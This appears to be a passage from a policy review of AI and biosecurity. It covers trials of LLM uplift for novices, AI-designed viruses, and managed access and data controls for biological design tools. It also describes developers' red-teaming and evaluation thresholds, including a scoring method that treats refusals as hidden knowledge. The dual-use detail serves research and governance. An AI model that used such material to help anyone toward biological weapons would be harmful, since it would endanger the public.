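In October 2023, Carter and colleagues expected LLMs to be most useful for laboratory methods that were already well described. They thought the LLMs of the time were unlikely to design a toxin or pathogen that was not already in the public literature. Several of the specialists they consulted believed that an LLM could quickly bring a newcomer to the level of an undergraduate, or even a doctoral student. Others doubted that it would help much more than a search engine or a video of someone doing the work. Carter and colleagues considered it very uncertain whether BDTs would ever reliably design anything as complex as a pathogen.

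By 2025 the forums were making stronger claims. Participants in NTI's Munich exercise that February concluded that AI is already making biological weapons easier to develop and increasing the worst harm they could do. The July 2025 statement more cautiously warned that AI could do both.

Little direct evidence about novices existed when the signatories published. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do. But experiments with people were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 comparison of 15 teams, which found no significant benefit from LLMs, and two laboratory pilots with eight and ten people. It also lists a trial of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that measured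 a 2.53-fold uplift. The signatories could not have known the result of the largest laboratory trial, which was still under way when the statement appeared.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests. Participants worked either with the internet alone or with the internet and several LLMs, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between the two conditions. The other 47 could program, and typically did one long task each under a single condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

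Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without LLMs to just over 17 per cent with them, or about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure of 4.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with an LLM divided by the odds without one.

On one test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with LLMs, while experts without LLMs scored 22.2 per cent. The novices with LLMs also beat the experts on two of the other three test sets that had expert scores. The comparison with experts somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. But the gap between the two groups of novices partly settles the disagreement of 2023, because it shows that, at least on written tests, an LLM helps a beginner far more than a search engine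 does.

The models often scored higher still when they worked alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, from May 2026, puts the latest models' scores on the same virology test at 55 to 61 per cent. Many novices evidently failed to get the best answers from the models or to recognise a good one.

LLMs gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the average score was 53.4 per cent with them and 58.2 per cent without. The organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, an explanation that fits the 2023 view that LLMs help mainly by finding and explaining published work. However, the organisers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

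### Novices in a laboratory

A person can answer a question correctly on a screen and still be unable to do the work in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a US nonprofit, gave laboratory tasks to 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who worked without guidance for eight weeks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use LLMs as well. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence but did not involve a dangerous pathogen.

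The trial's three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The LLMs therefore gave no detectable advantage on the main outcome.

The trial had limited power to detect an effect, though. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the LLM group to finish. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance if the effect tripled them.

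Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core, in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs multiply a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices would complete a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that 28 per cent would complete it with an LLM, with an interval of 15 to 52 per cent. The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that LLMs help at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

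Other results also suggested a modest benefit. People with LLMs usually got further through each task. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Over the eight weeks, the LLM group's opinion of its tools fell, while people in the internet group became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them.

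LLMs helped much more with tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work, and newer models cannot explain the difference because both studies used models from roughly the same period. The studies had different tasks and participants, but the 3.4-fold improvement on the computer tasks is well above the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval.

The trial could have overestimated or underestimated how much an LLM would help a real attacker. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, switched off the safety classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, and never required the novices to combine the tasks into one continuous project. On the other hand, the novices could use their LLMs only during the four-hour sessions and could not study at home, limits that a determined attacker would not face.

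The funders included Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity funder with a member in NTI's forum, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. Each had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. An alarming result would have supported the case for biosecurity funding, and a reassuring one would have suited the companies, so the two funders did not obviously stand to gain from the same result.

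The trial also tested expert judgement, on which the forums' claims mostly rest. In a companion survey, subject specialists and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the LLM group would finish the core tasks. They overestimated both the novices' ability and how much the LLMs would help.

### Where the novices went wrong

Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds biology tests for AI models, later reviewed the LLM group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) focuses on the DNA assembly task. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method of joining them, all of which they could do at a computer.

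Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people in the LLM group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them produced the right DNA. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones, so the gap doesn't show that poor lab technique was the main obstacle. The table shows how far all 77 people had got by their last attempt.

| Outcome of the DNA assembly task | People in the LLM group |
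|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |
| Total | 77 |

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41 per cent. The original count implied that all 56 had one, which would make the rate only 21 per cent. More people went wrong in planning than at the bench, and the LLM had often given them bad advice. Joe Torres, an author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Carter and colleagues had warned in 2023 that novices would struggle to spot such answers.

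The 41 per cent may be too high an estimate for everyone else, since people who planned well may also have been better at the practical work. Most of these 29 people still failed, so better advice would have helped with planning but left the difficulty of the practical work.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If so, a repeat of the trial might well show more uplift. Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of novices using those models.

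### Viruses designed by AI

The work on whole genomes is relevant to the second claim from 2023. Teran's first horizon scan reported 16 viable viruses from 302 AI designs. According to Hindustan Times, researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute designed the viruses using the models Evo 1 and Evo 2, and the viruses infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria.

An AI model can therefore design a complete, working viral genome, which Carter and colleagues could not assume. It is not yet reliable, since about 19 in 20 designs failed, but that matters less to a team that can make hundreds of designs and keep the ones that work.

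We can infer much less from this result about viruses that infect people. Researchers can see in a dish whether a virus kills bacteria, but how ill a new virus would make a person, and how easily it would spread, depends on far more than whether it can reproduce. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 US National Academies study that the Department of Defense requested, identified this complexity as the main limit on biological AI models. It concluded that the models could not predict disease or transmission accurately enough to design a virus capable of causing an epidemic.

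The National Academies found that existing tools could design simpler molecules, such as toxins, and that some of these might evade synthesis screening, a weakness that Microsoft researchers have also studied. A new toxin could be very dangerous, but it would not spread from person to person. The Academies said their assessment would change if better tools, together with automated laboratories, greatly reduced the need to test designs by experiment.

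### Is laboratory skill still a barrier?

Sceptics think the forums worry too much about information. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so finding them was never the hard part. Biologists learn their trade from more experienced colleagues and through repeated failure. Their samples are fragile and easily contaminated, and a beginner may not know for weeks that something has gone wrong. This kind of skill, which is hard to write down, is called tacit knowledge.

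Olvera's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included microbiologists. It sprayed what its members believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody, having made several mistakes in production and release. An attacker today would still have to obtain materials, check that the product worked and deliver it. But some of the cult's mistakes were errors of judgement, and a good enough AI adviser might catch similar ones.

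Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They note that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering living systems.

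Jia and colleagues also say that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Much of their argument depends on this claim, which they could hardly prove in public without helping an attacker.

Active Site's trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the participants who had only the internet for help kept cells alive, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. But only 9 of the 153 participants finished all three core tasks, after eight weeks in a laboratory they did not have to equip themselves.

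Robots might eventually make a beginner's manual skill less important. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an LLM wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA, and the assembly worked in all three attempts once the model had corrected its errors. But these were only three runs of one procedure, supervised by researchers who knew what to expect, so they do not show that a novice could run a laboratory. Olvera accepts that automation could replace much tacit knowledge, but says experts still have to calibrate the machines for each new kind of work.

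The other reply to the sceptics is that trials cannot keep up with the models. Hong and colleagues published almost six months after their last session, and by November 2026 the models they had tested were more than a year old. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months, if possible, and says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run them, more than cost. It also calls for pilot studies of uplift for experts, which will be harder to design. These studies matter because the forums' worst scenarios involve skilled teams using BDTs, while nearly all the published trials involve beginners.

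The 2025 trial tested earlier models, so sceptics cannot treat it as a measure of today's models. But the time that has passed does not show that today's models would do better in a laboratory.

### What companies report about their newest models

The AI company Reflection published its *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026. The report describes a trial in which 20 novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, ten using Reflection's model, Beam, and ten using a rival model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

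The trial had no group with only the internet, so it cannot show how much more either model helps people than the internet alone. It can help Reflection judge whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from a model that people can already use. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and these trials are at an early stage.

Anthropic made a much stronger claim in August 2026. According to Hindustan Times, the company wrote that its Fable 5 model "can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks", and that a malicious actor could use the same abilities to develop a biological weapon. This is the company's assessment of its own product. If it is right, the 2023 picture of LLMs as tools that mostly retrieve and explain published knowledge is out of date. Whether a novice could turn the model's answers into a working organism would still be unknown.

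### Which claims hold up?

| Claim | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs mainly repeat known information (2023) | Reasonable then, too narrow now | Models beat experts on troubleshooting tests, though none of the trials tested whether an LLM alone can design a new pathogen |
| Reliable whole-genome design is uncertain (2023) | Still true for viruses that infect people | AI has designed working viruses that infect bacteria, with a low success rate |
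| AI is lowering barriers for novices (2025) | Supported for work at a computer, unproven in the laboratory | Large gains in Zhang and colleagues' study, a small and uncertain gain in Hong and colleagues' trial |
| AI is raising the ceiling of harm (2025) | Plausible for toxins, not shown for epidemic viruses | The National Academies' 2025 assessment |
| AI could help design pathogens worse than natural ones "within the next few years" (2025) | Too early to judge | Only 16 months had passed by November 2026 |
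| AI makes a complete attack more likely to succeed | Untested | No published trial covers acquiring materials, testing a weapon and delivering it |

The July 2025 statement fits this evidence better than the Munich participants' conclusion. The participants described something as already happening that researchers have measured only in part.

Even a clear laboratory result would not be a direct measure of the risk of an attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. The same kinds of people overestimated the effect of LLMs in the first trial, but a doubling would still be serious if the outbreak could become a pandemic.

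## What did the forums propose for specialised biological AI tools?

Most proposals for regulating AI in 2023 focused on LLMs. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warned that such rules might work poorly for small, openly released BDTs.

Later figures support this warning. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Universities built most of the published models, and most are small. The largest training runs for biology-specific models use about a hundredth of the computing power of leading LLM runs, so a rule that applied only to the largest AI training runs would miss them. About 58 per cent of the models come with the code to run them, and 46 per cent with their training data. Only 3.8 per cent are restricted to a service the developer controls.

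About one model in five is adapted from an earlier one, and 58 derive from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. A safeguard added to a popular base model could therefore carry over to many later tools, but developers who disliked it could keep using the old version without it.

### How many tools carry a safeguard?

Epoch AI found a documented safeguard for 3.2 per cent of the models, or about 38. More than half of these are leading LLMs, which Epoch AI counted as general-purpose tools for biology. Among the remaining models, the share is 1.4 per cent, or about 17. The published percentages imply that 11 of the 17 had extra training to make them safer, six had dangerous sequences removed from their training data, and one filtered requests or results during use. These add up to 18, so at least one model must have used more than one method.

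Epoch AI got these numbers by searching three databases of scientific papers, which returned roughly 34,000 results. LLMs discarded the papers that did not describe a relevant model and then extracted details from the rest. People checked every safeguard the LLMs reported, so the 17 are probably real. But they reviewed only 72 models fully by hand, and an LLM may have overlooked a safeguard in one of the others. The count is also a poor guide to tools that drug companies keep to themselves. The true share could therefore be somewhat higher. Epoch AI did not test whether any of the safeguards work.

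Most BDTs seem able to do little harm, which makes the low share less worrying. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading tools for their Global Risk Index and rated 13 (23 per cent) "Red", meaning of high concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The share among all BDTs is probably lower, because the index covered only state-of-the-art tools. The share of high-risk tools with a safeguard would be a more useful measure than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI removes the safeguard data from its public database and offers it to researchers with a legitimate interest, which is a form of managed access.

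### How the Munich participants judged six options

NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested removing virus and toxin data from training, supporting a platform for managed access, and writing a framework to guide it. The 14 participants in NTI's 2025 Munich exercise considered these ideas alongside others, so they were partly judging their host's existing proposals.

Severance and colleagues describe the participants' views without scores or vote counts, so the order below the top option is approximate. A dash means they report no clear judgement.

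| Option | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Cost to science | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Moderate to high | Feasible | Low, if done properly | Most promising |
| Incentives, such as grants and tax breaks | Promising, especially within one country | – | Low | Supported |
| Built-in screening of a tool's output | Medium to high | Medium | – | Valuable but limited |
| Norms, such as codes of conduct | Doubtful against determined attackers | Fairly easy | – | Contested |
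| Punishment, such as prosecution or sanctions | Disputed | Doubtful between countries | – | Most divisive |
| Controls on training data | Disputed | Low | Potentially high | Mostly rejected |

Participants liked incentives because governments can already influence the laboratories they fund. For example, a funding agency could make biosecurity a condition of its grants. Participants disagreed most about punishment. Some thought it would deter people, others doubted that countries could agree on how to enforce it, and a few suggested that it could work only within one country.

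Managed access also drew interest outside Munich. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants at the side event RAND and NTI held in Paris the same month discussed access controls, secure computing and auditing. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera's (2025) report for EBRC, also begins with controls on access to models.

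### Managed access, step by step

In January 2026, NTI published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which draws on six case studies of existing or planned schemes, interviews with 15 other people and an online workshop. More than 30 experts contributed, including Rivera, but Carter and Butchello alone are responsible for the text. Sentinel Bio, which commissioned Epoch AI's count, also funded the framework. Developers are not required to follow it.

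The developer first judges how much the tool could help someone cause harm. The framework describes possible misuses for eight types of tool and names three features that may justify a higher risk level: the use of new laboratory data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything known, and the ability to work across many kinds of organism. The developer then assigns the tool to one of four levels.

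The developer next decides what to release. A model consists of its code, its training data and its weights, which are the numbers set during training. The code alone may be enough for a reviewer to judge a new technique. With the code and the weights, a skilled user can run the model, change it and pass it on. The developer can instead keep the model on a server and let people send it requests through an application programming interface (API). Because users then get results without holding a copy, the framework allows lighter checks on them.

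| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs carrier viruses for gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
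| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and tested against new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A user must have a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group to count as identifiable and legitimate. If users must also have a reason to use the tool, the developer checks their identity more strictly, for example by video call or passport, and they must show some connection to science, such as publications or their employer's work. For a specific project, the developer also checks documents such as a grant and may call a colleague who knows the plans. Even these checks are lighter than those DNA manufacturers often make for risky orders, partly because a biological design tool produces only a file.

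The host can record how people use the tool. Several interviewees thought that simply watching the number and pattern of requests would reveal unusual use. The host could then question the user or refuse a request, and a few participants suggested involving the police in serious cases. Carter and Butchello say that many of these methods still need development. None of them works on a downloaded copy, so for tools at levels 3 and 4 the licence should forbid users to share the model.

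The framework asks platforms to apply clear and defensible criteria consistently, but it has no appeals procedure for scientists who are turned away. For access to pathogen data, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guaranteed response time and a right of appeal to an independent body. It cites the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Scientists have complained that some of the decisions seem arbitrary, and challenging one is difficult or impossible. A platform for BDTs could easily adopt the proposed response times and appeals.

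### A low-risk and a high-risk tool

Suppose the chemist with the factory tank wants to know whether her new enzyme will bind to the chemical it must break down. A tool that predicts this fits NTI's example of level 1. Its developer publishes the code, data and weights under an open licence, and the chemist downloads them without giving her name. Nobody has to approve her access, so there is no decision for her to appeal, and nobody records what she does with the files.

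A virologist at a public health institute wants to know whether a vaccine will still protect people as a dangerous virus changes. The tool she could use to find out was trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and its developer tested it against new laboratory data, so it belongs at level 4. Its predictions could help her choose a vaccine, but someone else could use them to design a more harmful virus.

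The developer keeps this tool on a server. The virologist registers with her work email address, shows her identity card on a video call and explains why she needs the tool. The developer finds her publications and gives her access through the API. If she sends far more requests than expected, or asks about a virus unrelated to her work, the developer can ask her why.

Later the researcher wants the weights, so that she can adapt the tool to her own data. She now has to show her grant and project plan, and the developer calls her head of department. If the developer refuses, she might still be able to adapt the tool through the API, since some APIs let users add data and adapt a model without seeing its weights.

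### What could go wrong with the tiers?

In this system, developers assign risk levels to their own tools, and a higher level means more work for them. Carter and Butchello would like biosecurity experts to help with the assessment but acknowledge that many developers cannot get such help. They also say that nobody has established the best way to assign risk levels. Developers could therefore assign different levels to similar tools in good faith, or deliberately choose a lower level to avoid the extra work.

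A tool's risk can also change after its release. Under the framework, a general genome model is at level 2 if nobody has tested it in a laboratory, and successful tests of novel designs may justify a higher level. Researchers have since used the Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. If a developer raises a model's level after publishing its weights, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

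Cost may be the biggest problem for university groups. Someone has to write the licence, then pay for the server and check users for as long as the tool exists, even as staff change. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. This would use one of the incentives the Munich group favoured to support managed access, its preferred safeguard. They also want shared platforms that check users for many tools at once.

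The checks were also easier to design when the user was a person. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes biological tools as components of increasingly automated workflows. If a verified scientist lets an AI agent use her account, the developer knows who she is but may not know who or what is choosing the requests. A few people told Carter and Butchello that an API with basic user checks could make LLMs or other bots less likely to gain access. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), some LLM companies are also limiting how quickly the public can use agents that operate biological tools.

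### Screening what a tool produces

Developers can also build a check into the tool that compares each design with sequences, structures or functions associated with dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the check finds a match, the tool withholds the design or sends it to a person for review.

Most of the Munich participants saw value in screening, but several thought the technology was immature, and one said that current tools "aren't very good". Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that screening is fundamentally unsuited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, so a harmful design that resembles nothing known could pass. They propose vetting users instead, in three tiers modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering checks.

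Other researchers still want to improve screening. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, the journal version of RAND's earlier work, includes filters on the inputs and outputs of biological design tools among its priorities. NTI says it has developed a new screening method to guard against misuse of these tools.

Feldman and colleagues are probably right that no screen can catch every dangerous design. But checks on users can also fail, because a qualified scientist may have bad intentions and a criminal may steal an honest scientist's password. A screen that recognised only known threats could still help in both cases. It would have to run on the developer's server, since anyone with the full model could switch it off, so even people who put more faith in screening have reason to support managed access.

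### Should some pathogen data be off limits?

Developers can leave some pathogen data out of a model's training, or data holders can restrict who gets the data. Both of these data controls rely on BDTs learning from examples. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* predicts that BDTs will still need large biological datasets, and Epoch AI thinks that a shortage of good data holds the field back more than a shortage of computing power.

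There is some evidence that excluding data from training weakens a model's abilities in that area. The developers of the protein model ESM3 and the genome model Evo 2 excluded certain viral data, and both models did worse on virus-related tasks, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. But researchers have found that further training can restore some of the missing ability, so exclusion offers limited protection once a model's weights are public.

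The Munich participants pointed out that much biological data is already public, and they feared that data controls would slow research on new medicines. They disagreed about whether the controls would prevent harmful results over the long term.

The point about public data does not apply to the data controls NTI had put to participants, which covered only data that were not yet public or that scientists would produce in future. Severance and colleagues acknowledge that participants said little about either kind. The group therefore mostly rejected restricting existing public data, a measure that few of the later proposals recommend.

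By contrast, more than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI such as bioweapons development, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. The conference marked 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists debated the safety of their new techniques.

Bloomfield and colleagues then proposed how such controls might operate, using five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) that would apply only to newly created data. BDLs are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

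| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Data on important traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on important traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
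| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their programs to the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Training a large AI model inside such a system would be harder, because it would need far more computing power and the finished model might also have to stay inside.

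Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify each dataset before collecting it, and a committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as those with government grants. If Congress did not act quickly, the NIH could issue a first version. During a serious outbreak, the restrictions would be lifted for the pathogen responsible so scientists could share data at once.

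The Munich group's complaint about public data applies more to some levels of the proposal than to others. A new virus sequence at BDL-1 may add little to the many that anyone can already download. Restrictions should make more difference at BDL-4, where the data come from experiments that few laboratories have done. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary. They assume that a model needs experimental results to learn the most dangerous skills, and say they would have to revise the system if models could learn enough from sequences alone.

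Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed advice on which data are risky, so some "make their best guess". She wants legitimate researchers to have the data but objects to posting them where nobody can track who downloads them.

Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, gives managed data access a more commercial purpose. He proposes a framework to help connect American biological data, which he says sit in separate systems that do not work together. Scientists might accept controls more readily if they also got better organised data. Stricter data controls could also allow more openness with models, because a developer would have less reason to withhold a model if the data needed to make it dangerous were hard to get.

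### Would managed access damage open science?

Many journals and funders require biologists to publish their tools and data openly. A group at a US national laboratory told Carter and Butchello that it had few places to publish results from its epidemic model because it could not release the model. Young researchers who need publications would have good reason to avoid such a restriction.

The Munich participants replied that scientists value openness for its practical benefits, such as easy access, independent checks and maintenance, and that a well-run platform might provide these too. Under NTI's framework, the least risky tools would stay completely open, and reviewers could see a restricted model in full when they needed to. This is a good answer for most BDTs, but a weaker one for a scientist who wants to take a high-risk model apart and build something new, because she would need permission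 to begin. Some scientists may also be unwilling to identify themselves. One interviewee said scientists might fear funding cuts or intimidation if others learned what they were studying.

The other main objection is the Munich participants' concern about fair access. Carter and Butchello respond that an open model is often of little use to a laboratory without powerful computers or a programmer. An API can provide the computing power and a simpler way to use the tool, so a small laboratory might gain more from a hosted tool than from a free download. Someone who lacks the usual credentials can also pass their checks by giving a reasonable explanation.

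Whether this reply holds depends on how the host runs the platform. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than an automated system, to judge unusual applications, and another participant wanted access to be free or cheap for all legitimate users. Both measures would add to the host's costs. Interviewees also warned that scientists abroad might struggle to use a platform run by the US government. An appeals procedure would help here too, because the host is most likely to wrongly refuse people whose institutions it does not know.

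### Which developers have adopted any of this?

Some well-known developers already limit access to their tools or exclude some data from training, though not always for biosecurity reasons. Carter and Butchello describe several of these restrictions, and Epoch AI and Bloomfield et al. describe the data exclusions.

| Developer or tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AlphaFold 3 | Anyone can use a version online; academic and other noncommercial users can download the weights |
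| EvolutionaryScale, ESM3 | Offers the model through an API and a smaller version openly; the open version excludes certain viral data |
| Arc Institute, Evo 2 | Excludes certain viral data from training |
| Microsoft, with IBBIS | Restricts data and tools from a study of weaknesses in DNA screening, with tiers of access |
| CEPI | Plans tiered access to its data and AI tools for pandemic preparedness |

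AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins and other molecules interact, much like NTI's example of a tool that anyone may download, but Google DeepMind gives the weights only to noncommercial users. Commercial interests probably explain this restriction at least as well as biosecurity does. Evo 2 resembles NTI's level 2 example, for which users should identify themselves before downloading the full model, but its weights are public.

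CEPI's plan is closest to what NTI has in mind. CEPI is building the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a system for researchers, vaccine manufacturers and health officials around the world, and plans to set access rules according to how easily someone could misuse each dataset or tool. Three CEPI staff members contributed to NTI's framework. But CEPI had already committed to such a platform when NTI published the framework, and the other developers in the table had also made their choices by then. NTI used several of these schemes as models, so they are not evidence that developers followed its advice.

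## What did they ask of developers of large language models?

NTI's 2023 report recommended that AI developers apply existing guardrails widely. In detail, Carter and colleagues asked them for five measures:

1. Test each model before wide release, using people who know AI, biosecurity and microbiology.
2. Include red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get dangerous help from the model.
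3. Train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and update this training as models improve.
4. Give users a way to report hazardous answers, and improve the safeguards in response.
5. Keep control of the model, for example by offering it only through an API.

Later forums mostly refined the first request. NTI's October 2024 working group wanted standard tests and outside bodies to run them. The July 2025 statement included no task specifically for companies.

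None of the five requests specified a threshold for passing. The specialists interviewed in 2023 differed on what would make a model safe. They also saw legal limits on testing. For example, checking whether a model could obtain a controlled chemical would be illegal, and a test with a harmless substitute would only partly show whether it could.

### Which steps came first?

Leading developers were already doing much of this. By October 2023, according to Carter and colleagues, many had taken part in red-teaming, and some trained their models to refuse certain requests. Users could access GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM only through a service the developer controlled. Some companies also gave new models to a small group of testers before releasing them to everyone else. NTI was therefore mostly asking other developers to adopt the leaders' practices. Staff from some of the leading developers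 had taken part in the project.

Hazard reporting was less established. Interviewees suggested that developers could set it up, perhaps with cash rewards. OpenAI now has a $50,000 bounty programme for people who find failures in its biological safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. The programme is narrower than NTI requested because only vetted applicants can take part.

The companies also acted before the forum's statement in 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help, so it released the model in May under stricter protections called ASL-3 (Anthropic's *System card* (2025)). In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected its next models to reach "High" capability in biology, the second-highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI began treating models as having High capability in July, the same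 month as the forum's statement.

### How does a biological evaluation work?

Evaluators start with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI, in what setting and by what route. They choose questions or tasks that represent a difficult step on that route, test the AI on them repeatedly, and compare its score with that of experts or novices.

Some tests consist of hard questions about laboratory work. Others give an AI agent a long task on a computer, such as rebuilding a published biological model from the scientific papers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a harmless example from OpenAI, which collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. For each result, the model reads about the experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished,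 the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

Comparing a model's score with people's scores makes it meaningful. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on a test of virology troubleshooting, while experts scored 21.6 per cent.

The developer then compares the score with a threshold. OpenAI did this in October 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for biologists that refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports the results of one test of hazardous knowledge, for which OpenAI's indicative threshold for High is 80 per cent. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3 per cent of the questions correctly and refused 9.4 per cent. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because safety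 training may hide what a model knows. This raised the model's score to 85.0 per cent, above the threshold. With the same adjustment, the model exceeded the High threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the model's High classification.

A threshold matters only if crossing it changes what the developer does. The three leading American developers use different levels:

| Developer | Levels | Result | Response |
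|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, then Critical | GPT-Rosalind-6: High | Approved organisations only |
| Anthropic | CB-1 (known weapons), then CB-2 (novel weapons) | Claude Mythos 5.1: CB-1 but not CB-2 | Full biology abilities for selected organisations; extra blocks in the public version |
| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold, then Critical Capability Level | Gemini 3 Pro: alert threshold only | Precautionary safeguards |

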